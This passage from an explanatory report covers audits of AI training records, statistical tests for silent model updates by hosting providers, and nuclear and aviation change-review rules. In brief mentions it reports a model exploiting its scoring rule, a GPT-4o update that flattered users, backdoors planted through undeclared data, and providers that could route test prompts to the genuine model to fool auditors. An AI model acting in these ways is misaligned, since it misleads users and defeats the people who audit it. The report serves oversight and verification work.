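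The checker tests whether the order fits by looking for memorisation. A model predicts text better just after training on it, so its error on each batch of documents, relative to its error on unseen text, should be lowest at the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and could detect several kinds of forgery. Their new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

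The memorisation test can't reveal documents that the developer never declared, since the checker doesn't know what to look for. Rerunning suspicious stretches of training catches larger additions but can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places. That could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist in advance, so it could not verify the last 100 steps of Letters 2.3.

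Liu and Sharma's system, the most practical so far, writes a signed entry for every training step. Each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. While training continues, the software also replays a random sample of steps. If the developer cheats in $m$ steps and the software replays each step with probability $p$, the chance that the replays miss all of them is

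$$(1-p)^m.$$

At the 1% rate that Liu and Sharma used, 500 dishonest steps would escape detection 0.7% of the time, but ten would escape 90% of the time. A compressed fingerprint of the weights provides a second check, designed to make small, isolated alterations harder to hide. For a model with two billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. An auditor can ask whether a given text was in the training data, which is what the auditor of the blood-thinner letters needs to know.

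The fast version of the system relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, but a large AI company may well have staff who could. A simpler remedy for a short run is to let an outsider replay every step. The maker of Letters 2.3 could have all 600 example-based steps replayed for about the price of training twice, whereas the software would replay only about six of them at a 1% rate.

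Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust either the developer's machines or the chip manufacturer. They let a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. But for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, the method that trains an adapter, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 600 steps would take 20 to 40 hours. The maker of Letters could wait that long for a monthly release, but this method is too slow for a developer to prove the pretraining of a large model.

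*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving training out of the proof. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed weights get on them. Because of this order, the developer can't tune the model to the test. For a model of 13 billion weights, proving the main parts of the calculation took 131 seconds, and an auditor could check the result in under half a second.

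This kind of proof may help a safety case more than a proof of training would, because a safety case is about what the model does. However, the scores measure the probability the model assigns to a given text, which is quite different from what it would do over a long task with tools. The proof also applies only to a copy of the weights rounded to integers.

### What a perfect record leaves open

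If every hash matched and someone had proved every step, the auditor would know exactly how the maker produced Letters 2.3, but not whether it recommends safe doses. Records of physical equipment are more useful for predicting performance. An engineer can calculate a pump's flow from its model number and speed, using well-tested relationships. No one can similarly calculate the doses in a new letter from a list of training letters. Cursor wrote Composer's scoring rule, but needed monitoring to discover how the model had learned to exploit it.

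A good record does make it much easier to decide what to test. Choi and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows the training data can choose better tests than one who can only query the finished model. The auditor of Letters knows which drug, unit and four releases are in doubt, so a sensible start would be to generate a few hundred drafts about blood thinners from each release and have a pharmacist check the doses. If errors appear, the maker can retrain without the 300 letters and see whether the errors go away. The maker can run that experiment only because the record preserved everything else about the original training.

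## Detecting changes that were not announced

The auditor of Letters could trace the wrong doses because the maker had kept a record and shared it. Customers of a hosted model rarely see such a record. If the provider changes the model without telling them, known as a silent update, they may find out only when the answers get worse. Sometimes the provider hasn't noticed the change either.

### Changes that users noticed first

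The table lists eight changes that caused trouble in 2025 and 2026. Six come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The other two concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

| Change | Began | Lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt | 14 May 2025 | Several hours | Users saw off-topic answers |
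| Outdated instructions reaching Grok | 7 July 2025 | 16 hours | Public posts on X |
| Claude requests going to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 days until the first fix | User reports |
| Faulty setting that corrupted Claude's text | 25 August 2025 | 8 days | User reports |
| Bug in how software chose Claude's tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | User reports |
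| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 34 days | User complaints |
| Loss of earlier reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 15 days | User complaints |
| Length limits in Claude Code's system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 4 days | Wider tests during an investigation |

The wrong-server fault was hard to notice because it affected only some requests for Claude Sonnet 4. Those requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first the share was 0.8%, but a routine change in how the company distributed requests across servers raised it to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

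Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A workaround had been hiding the token-choice bug. Engineers had added it in December 2024 for a different fault, which sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. Engineers could not have learned of the risk from a change record, because nobody knew that the workaround was hiding a second bug.

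The Grok changes came to light much faster because their effects were conspicuous. In May, someone bypassed xAI's review process and edited the system prompt, according to the company's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes. xAI responded by publishing its prompts. It also promised a team to watch for such incidents around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

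In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments. xAI blamed an update to another piece of code that added outdated instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) points to xAI's edit to the published prompt a few days earlier, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Outsiders could read that edit, but the published prompt would probably not have shown them instructions that other code was adding.

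The 2026 cases involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Only one of the three changes, the loss of reasoning, was a bug. Anthropic had explained the new reasoning default to users in the product. It had also tested the length limits for weeks without finding a regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. None of the changes affected Anthropic's API, so a customer monitoring the same models there would not have detected them.

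The provider reported no change to the weights in any of the eight cases. A customer who could verify only the weights would have missed everything in the table. Weights do change in some other incidents, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Saving some of a model's answers and checking whether it still gives them is not a reliable way to detect a change. Most services pick tokens at random, so the answers can differ even when the model has not changed. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but the answers can still vary.

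Rounding only partly explains the variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time it repeats one multiplication on the same numbers. But the software processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Willison quotes the article's main conclusion, that the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, varies unpredictably.

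The contents of a batch can also matter. Some models send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that experts have limited capacity, so other customers' text in the same batch can affect which experts handle a given token.

Once one token differs, the model generates each later token from a different input, so the rest of the answer may diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. That software is slower, and it guarantees identical answers only if the hardware and code stay the same. For an ordinary service, a tester has to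 compare how often the model gives each answer before and after a suspected change.

### Testing from outside

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to the problem in 2023, when they put the same questions to the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models and measured large drops on some tasks. Critics replied that some of the drops came from changes in format. For example, the later GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the scoring program counted the code as broken. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues add in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these were openly different versions, so the comparison did not show a silent update. Repeating fixed questions is also expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

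Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself, so nobody has to decide which answers are correct. The tester collects old and new answers to the same prompts and calculates

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}},$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity of two answers to one prompt, based on the number of positions where they have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and $D$ is close to zero. To find out how large $D$ could be by luck, the software can shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random and recalculate, many times over. The tester reports a change if the real $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

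Gao and colleagues used this test on 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one company. All 31 offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those weights. The test could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, using only prompts from Wikipedia. It did so more than half the time after 42 training steps. This supports the worry that training a model to write better code could affect its refusals.

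Chauvin and colleagues use the token probabilities that some providers return along with an answer. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. After several repeats, they average the value for each candidate and compare the averages with earlier ones:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{new}}\right|.$$

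A token's probability contains far more information than a single chosen token. If the probability falls from 60% to 58%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs thousands of answers to notice. Using probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Training a low-rank adapter was harder to detect because, in their measurements, one step moved the weights about 3,000 times less.

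They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Most of the suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed. The method's main limitation is that it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned.

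Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that doesn't need the probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied for first place at temperature zero. Because rounding varies, an unchanged model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers found border inputs for about three quarters of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method requires control of the temperature, so it can't be used as designed on GPT-6 Astra.

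The newest method, from October 2026, needs no special settings. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose at random from a short list of, for example, letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some items more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 earlier answers per question from a trusted endpoint. The software then combines the five comparisons, giving the most weight to strong differences, so a strong difference on one question isn't masked when the other four show little.

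The table compares the four methods. Where it reports accuracy as a score, the score is the chance that a changed model gets a higher reading than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What the tester needs | One test | Cost | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of texts (Gao and colleagues) | Text | 250 answers | Under $1 a test | Median 77.4% of changes detected, at a 5% false-alarm rate |
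| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | 10 one-token answers | $0.14 a year if hourly | 0.915 |
| Border inputs | Temperature of zero | 15 one-token answers | $2.20 a year if hourly | 0.90 |
| Random choices (Miao and colleagues) | Text, and a trusted endpoint to compare with | 250 short answers | $0.003 to $0.048 a test | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |

These figures come from tests of different difficulty. The 99.5% is for detecting the replacement of one whole model with another, which is much easier than detecting a little fine-tuning. It also barely reflects false alarms, because Miao and colleagues averaged over 16 models, only one of which was the genuine one. A 5% false-alarm rate would lower that average by just 0.3 percentage points. On the benchmark of small changes that Chauvin and colleagues built for token probabilities, Gao's test scored only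 0.67.

A positive result doesn't show what changed. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added instructions such as a request for lowercase answers, their test reported a difference at least 99% of the time for DeepSeek Flash. The test was less sensitive for Claude Sonnet 5.5, detecting minor changes to its settings at most 31% of the time. This sensitivity may be useful for checking a safety claim, since a new system prompt can matter as much as new weights, but it seriously weakens the test as evidence that a company has swapped the model.

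A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions, such as a single letter "x" sent every hour, and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids recognisable patterns. The tester requests one answer to each prompt and checks where it ranks among answers from a genuine copy of the model. If the models match, the ranks are spread evenly. But the tester has to run that copy, so the method can't be used on models whose weights are secret.

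### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose that the maker of Letters pays a host to run its model and has found a border input to which the model replies "A" half the time and "B" half the time. Every hour it requests $n$ answers, and it raises an alarm if either letter is missing. Even if nothing has changed, all $n$ answers will be the same with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

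A change that breaks the tie completely will always trigger the alarm. A smaller change might only shift the split to 80–20, and whether that triggers it depends on $n$.

| Answers per test | False alarm if nothing changed | Alarm if the split moves to 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 1% |

With three answers, the maker would get about six false alarms a day. With 20, it would get almost none, but it would nearly always miss the smaller change because "B" would still appear occasionally. Counting the letters works better. If the maker requests 100 answers and raises an alarm when "A" appears fewer than 35 or more than 65 times, the false-alarm rate is about 0.2% and the maker detects the 80–20 split more than 99.9% of the time.

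Even this test would raise about 16 false alarms a year if it ran hourly. Monitoring of 189 endpoints found 0.86 suspected real changes per endpoint per year, so most alarms would be false. After each alarm, the maker could immediately request another 100 answers and act only if that batch also fails. False alarms would then occur about once in 35 years if the two batches were independent. The batches probably aren't independent, because a busy server could skew both in the same direction. The maker should therefore first measure how the split varies over an ordinary week.

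Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to detect. Suppose a misconfigured server always replies "A" and receives 16% of requests, the share in Claude's worst hour. "A" then appears 58% of the time, and the 100-answer test raises an alarm only about 6% of the time. If the server received 0.8% of requests, the original share, "A" would appear 50.4% of the time, and the maker would need roughly 300,000 answers for a 90% chance of noticing. Users gave Anthropic better evidence than this test could have, because they reported the particular answers that had gone wrong.

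### What a provider can attest

The provider can also supply evidence of what it ran, which is called attestation. Customers of a hosted model have no weights file to check, so the evidence has to be about the model's answers.

Karvonen and colleagues make the random choice of tokens repeatable. In the common sampling method they use, the software adds a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to each token's score $z_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

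$$z_i + T g_i.$$

If the provider discloses the random seed, a checker with a trusted copy of the model can generate the same random numbers and work out which token the model should have chosen. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and the mismatches are usually near-ties between two tokens. With about 300 tokens, the checker can almost perfectly distinguish the full model from a version quantized to four bits. The method can also detect token-selection errors like the one that affected Claude in August 2025, although some small errors were hard to separate from ordinary hardware differences.

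The checker needs the weights and the complete input, including any secret system prompt. For a closed model, only the provider and auditors it trusts can use the method. When the weights are published, anyone can already use the method by requesting answers at temperature zero, which needs no seed.

The provider could also send a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A checker can then detect four-bit quantization from as few as two tokens. However, the fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write anything, run the genuine model over it and send a matching fingerprint. Requiring the fingerprint would still deter a provider that wants to save money, since it would have to run the expensive model anyway.

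Zero-knowledge proofs could also cover each answer, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token letter would take about nine days. Sealed chips like those used to attest to training could do this much faster by signing a hash of the weights and code they have loaded.

Attestation covers only what its specification includes. If xAI had attested to Grok's weights alone, the evidence would have remained valid throughout both incidents. An outside test can detect changes anywhere in the system if they affect the answers, but it may miss them if the tester chooses the wrong prompts or too few of them. Neither method can establish whether a change made the system less safe.

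Attestation and testing work best together. OpenAI's deprecated system fingerprint was a code that served as unsigned attestation. Customers had to trust that it was accurate, but they knew to test again when it changed. If a provider offered such a code for the whole service, customers could check it with a cheap hourly test. A lasting shift in the answers while the code stayed the same would mean that the code was wrong or incomplete.

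## Screening a change at a nuclear plant under 10 CFR 50.59

Someone who discovers or plans a change still has to decide who should examine it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, covers this decision in section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. A company that runs a plant can approve many changes itself but needs the NRC's permission for others.

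Companies compare each proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report (the safety report), which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and contains its accident analyses. The NRC uses the rule to limit its own reviews to changes that could undermine the basis on which it granted the licence.

### From proposal to decision

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, publishes guidance on the rule called NEI 96-07, which the NRC has endorsed. Under this guidance, a company does the design work first and turns to 50.59 "after determining that a proposed activity is safe and effective" (quoted in Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*).

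The company first checks whether the rule applies. The rule does not cover maintenance that restores equipment to its designed condition, such as replacing a pump with an identical one from the same vendor. Some other changes come under regulations with more specific criteria. A change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, always requires a licence amendment.

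Next, an engineer screens the change by checking whether it affects a design function, the way operators perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the equipment will do its job. The engineer also checks for changes to procedures, including how long operators have to respond to an alarm, and for tests that would take equipment outside the limits in the safety report. An equivalent pump from another maker may need no further evaluation, but replacing a pump's manual switches with a digital controller changes how operators control it, so that change needs a full evaluation.

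In the evaluation, engineers compare the change with eight criteria. If it meets none of them, the company may go ahead without asking the NRC for approval. It must write down its reasons and keep that record until the licence ends if the change was to the plant, or for five years if it was to a procedure. It must also send the NRC a brief summary of such changes at least every 24 months, so the agency might first read about a new pump controller nearly two years after the plant began using it. NRC inspectors visit between summaries, but they examine only a sample of evaluations.

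If the change meets any of the criteria, the company must get a licence amendment before making it. The NRC then notifies the public, who can request a hearing, and its staff write a safety evaluation explaining why they approve or refuse the change. NEI 96-07 also allows the company to redesign the change so that it no longer needs approval.

### The eight criteria

The table puts the criteria in plain words, with invented examples.

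| The company needs an amendment if the change would... | Example |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent | Extra vibration makes a pipe more likely to break |
| Make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | A new pump controller fails more often than the old one |
| Make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse | A slower valve lets more radioactive material escape |
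| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | A smaller backup filter catches less when the main one fails |
| Create the possibility of an accident of a different type | Workers store hydrogen where the safety report considers no explosion |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | Shared software could stop both pumps, but the report considers losing only one |
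| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | The company raises the permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel |
| Depart from a method of evaluation in the safety report | Engineers calculate stresses in pipes with a different kind of program |

The regulation does not define "more than a minimal increase" numerically. The NRC adopted this wording in a revision published in the Federal Register (1999), after a long argument about how strict the rule should be. An earlier staff draft was criticized in a letter from about 1998, published by the NRC, for amounting to a limit of "zero increase" and having no working definition of "minimal". According to an NRC staff paper (1999), many commenters expected engineers to judge changes in probability qualitatively, and engineers can still do so. A limit of zero would have sent many trivial changes to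 the NRC, because almost any new part alters some probability slightly. The present wording avoids this, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether the same change to a pump causes more than a minimal increase.

No such allowance applies to new types of accident or new results of a malfunction. If the change makes one possible, the company needs an amendment, even if the event is unlikely. The rule is stricter here because the safety report contains no analysis of the event, so there is nothing to measure an increase against.

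The criterion on methods guards against apparent safety gains that come only from a change in calculation. Suppose one computer program predicts a peak fuel temperature of 1,100 degrees in an accident, and a newer one predicts 1,000. The company seems to have gained 100 degrees of safety margin, although the plant itself hasn't changed. The rule therefore lets a company alter an element of its existing method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", where conservative means erring on the side of safety. The company can switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use.

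The eight criteria determine who must review a change, not whether it is safe. The new pump might need an amendment even if it is much safer than the old one, or it might pass all eight criteria with an unnoticed defect. Dapas and colleagues stress that, whatever the outcome of the evaluation, the company must still meet every other requirement, including those on checking designs and overseeing vendors.

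### A baseline that moves

Engineers compare a proposed change with the safety report "as updated". Under the rule, this means the last published report, which the company updates and sends to the NRC every two years, plus every change the company has accepted since then. An engineer who works from the published report alone could be comparing the new pump with an outdated description of the plant.

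Each accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the report originally had a valve closing in 10 seconds and the company has since accepted 10.5, an engineer who proposes 11 has to justify an increase of half a second rather than a full second. This keeps the report accurate, but it also lets a plant move a long way from its original design in steps that each look minimal. The same can happen to an AI model that its developers update in small steps.

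A sentence in NEI 96-07 made such drift easier. It could be read as letting a company compare a revised calculation method with the previous version, even if the safety report used an older one. Each of three revisions could then give "essentially the same" results as the version before it, while the third differed noticeably from the method the NRC had accepted. NRC staff discovered the problem while reviewing San Onofre, where the company had quoted guidance of this kind in its evaluations.

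### San Onofre

San Onofre was a nuclear plant in southern California with two working reactors, Units 2 and 3. Its owner, Southern California Edison, replaced some of the plant's largest components under 50.59 and closed both reactors within a few years.

The components were steam generators, in which hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them, making steam to drive the turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water in. Edison installed new steam generators, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later.

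The new generators were not identical to the old ones, although some press and industry accounts called them "like-for-like" replacements. Edison carried out both a screening and an evaluation. It concluded that it could install the generators without the NRC's prior approval and needed amendments only for related technical specifications, which covered tube inspection and repair and the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. In 2009, NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for Unit 2 and raised no issues.

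On 31 January 2012, one of Unit 3's new generators began to leak radioactive water, and operators quickly shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. The condition of the tubes was much more worrying, because more than 100 had worn significantly by rubbing against each other in their first period of operation. Unit 2 was already shut down for a planned inspection, which eventually found two tubes with similar wear.

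The cause was a design error. The flow of steam and water around the tubes was more severe than the designers had calculated. Together with other factors, this made the curved sections of the tubes unstable, and the flow made them vibrate so strongly that neighbouring tubes touched. The NRC found that Edison had broken a separate rule, on design control, by failing to verify that the design was adequate. It rated the violation as of low to moderate safety significance at Unit 3 and very low at Unit 2, where nothing had leaked.

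Edison never restarted either reactor. In October 2012 it proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. The NRC was overseeing the plan through a letter that confirmed what Edison had agreed to do before restarting. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that this process was in effect a licence amendment, which would give the public a right to a hearing. A licensing board agreed on 13 May 2013. On 7 June, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently, and the NRC's commissioners later set the board's decision aside because the closure had made it moot.

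### Would a licence amendment have helped?

Members of Congress and public interest groups questioned how Edison could replace such large components without prior approval. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014) examined whether Edison had needed an amendment and whether the NRC could have found the problem by reviewing one.

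Dapas and colleagues summarise the inspector general's three criticisms. The 2009 inspection had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in Edison's screening and evaluation. The team that the NRC sent after the leak had not documented whether Edison needed an amendment. NRC staff had not consistently reviewed San Onofre's updated safety reports, and had sometimes missed their own 90-day deadline for doing so. The last criticism is serious because the safety report is the baseline for every later evaluation.

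The inspector general also found that at least 14 methods of evaluation in the safety report had changed with the new generators, and that Edison mentioned none of them in its screening. Edison treated a switch from one computer program, ANSYS, to another, ABAQUS, as a change to an element of its method. NRC inspectors considered ABAQUS a different method, so Edison should have addressed whether the NRC had approved it for that purpose. They classed the violation as minor because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the change would have needed approval.

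NRC staff interpreted the case differently. Dapas and colleagues called the problems with 50.59 "tangential to the technical cause". Nobody had recognised the design error, so Edison could not have considered it in the evaluation, and 50.59 is not a process for checking designs. The NRC's team had concluded that Edison was entitled to install the generators without a licence amendment. The staff planned better guidance and training but judged the rule adequate even for large and complex components.

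The staff argue convincingly that the generators would still have had the wrong flow conditions if Edison had described every computer program correctly. It is less clear that an amendment review would have made no difference. A review would have given NRC specialists a chance to question the design before installation, though they might have accepted the same faulty calculations. The staff were also judging their own agency, and they seem to have seen a gap, since they planned to have inspection procedures flag major modifications that technical experts might need to examine before operation.

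Dapas and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the criteria can establish. They insist that 50.59 does not provide the final determination of safety. But they also argue that, if Edison did design the generators to avoid NRC review, as some suspected, this would be acceptable because a change that conforms to the criteria "demonstrates the continued adequate protection of public health and safety". An evaluation can demonstrate that only if the design information behind it is correct, and at San Onofre it was not. The leak there nevertheless exposed the public to almost no radiation.

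### The 2026 proposal

The NRC (2026) announced an overhaul of its reactor rules on 1 July 2026, in response to President Trump's 2025 executive order. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is more than 550 pages long and would change 50.59 in two ways. It appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, with public comments due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

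The first change would give companies a numerical way to show that the likelihood of an accident or malfunction has increased no more than minimally. They would use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the frequency of events such as a power cut with the chance that each safety system fails. Its two main results are the core damage frequency (how often the reactor's fuel would suffer serious damage) and the large early release frequency (how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early in an accident). Both are rates per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

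The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent technical advisers, gives the limits:

| | Most that one change may add, per reactor-year | Limit on the plant's total, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release frequency | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

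A change would have to stay below all four limits. The company would also have to preserve safety margins and "defence in depth", the principle that safety shouldn't depend on any single barrier or system. It would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The other six criteria would remain, and companies could still use qualitative judgement if they preferred.

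In an NRC (1997) paper, staff promised more management attention to any proposed change that added more than 1 in 10 million to the large early release frequency. The new limit for changes that a company could approve itself is half that. The staff also feared spending a lot of effort on changes in risk too small to estimate meaningfully. The advisory committee acknowledges questions about the quality and uncertainty of risk models, but considers them manageable after decades of peer review at operating plants.

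The second change concerns methods of evaluation. The NRC would approve a company's process for establishing that its models are credible, and the company could then make certain changes to those models without asking again. In this process, verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, validation compares its predictions with real measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far wrong the predictions could be. The NRC would have to approve the process separately for each method of evaluation, since a process that suits one kind of calculation may not suit another. According to the advisory committee, the company could approve only models that pose a low or medium risk.

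The NRC argues that the present rule discourages companies from adopting better models, because even a more accurate program can require an amendment. The complaint seems fair, because the software has improved a great deal since 1999. San Onofre is a reason for caution, since the fault there was in the calculation of flow conditions. A weak validation process would have let the company approve the faulty model with more confidence, while a demanding one might have exposed the error by comparing the calculation with measurements from similar equipment.

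The advisory committee supported the proposal "at a high level" but had several reservations. Its main concern about the numerical option was with the qualitative judgements it also requires. The draft guidance requires companies to document how they have maintained safety margins and defence in depth, but gives little help in deciding whether they have succeeded. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review amendments based on risk. Under the new option, the company would make them alone, so the committee recommended that the NRC's early audits focus on them.

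The NRC expects the new approach to models to be particularly useful for new types of reactor, whose designers could improve their models as data come in. The committee thought that those designers might struggle to use it, because they have little operating experience to validate their models against. More generally, it warned that so many changes, made so quickly, could contradict one another, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities.

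The proposal had apparently not become final by mid-November 2026, so the existing eight criteria still applied. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on the use of government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the executive order. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports another rule, announced on 12 November, that narrows the advisory committee's role by focusing its reviews on novel and safety-significant issues.

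### How twenty small changes add up

Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years and a large early release frequency of 2 per million. Over several years, the company makes twenty unrelated changes, each adding almost the maximum that the proposal allows.

| Per million reactor-years | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 2 |
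| Added by each change | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Added by all twenty | 10 | 1 |
| New total | 30 | 3 |
| Limit on the total | 100 | 10 |

Both risks have risen by half, and none of the changes needed the NRC's approval on these grounds. A single project that raised the core damage frequency by 10 per million would have added twenty times the limit for one change. The limits on total risk eventually stop the process, but this plant could make about 160 such changes before reaching them. Twenty changes at the limit is a pessimistic assumption, since many modifications add much less risk and some reduce it. But each evaluation covers only the latest change, so a company that wanted to see the trend would have to track the total itself.

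Changes can also interact, in which case simple addition gives the wrong answer. Imagine that an event requiring at least one of two backup pumps happens 0.003 times a year, that each pump fails 1% of the time, and that the failures are independent. If both pumps fail, the core is damaged. The contribution to core damage frequency is

$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or 0.3 per million reactor-years. The company gives one pump a cheaper motor that fails 2% of the time. The contribution rises to 0.6 per million, an increase of 0.3, which is below the limit of 0.5.

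A year later, the company wants to put the same motor in the other pump. Compared with the original plant, this change also adds 0.3 per million and appears to pass. But the first pump is now less reliable, so the second motor would raise the contribution from 0.6 to 1.2 per million. That increase of 0.6 is over the limit, so the change doesn't qualify for self-approval by this route. An engineer whose risk model still had the old motor in the first pump would miss this and approve the change.

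## Classifying changes to aircraft and to cars updated over the air

US aviation rules sort changes to an approved design by their effect, much as 10 CFR 50.59 does for nuclear plants. The rules also determine which year's safety standards a changed aircraft must meet, because the FAA keeps tightening its standards while old type certificates remain in use.

### From a minor change to a new certificate

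eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, as in force in August 2026, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved, by a method the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any supporting data. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply the data and show that the change and every area it affects meet the applicable standards.

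Section 21.101 of Title 14, known as the changed product rule, determines which standards apply. By default, they are the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer may use an older version if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", that it doesn't affect the area the standard covers, or that meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold.

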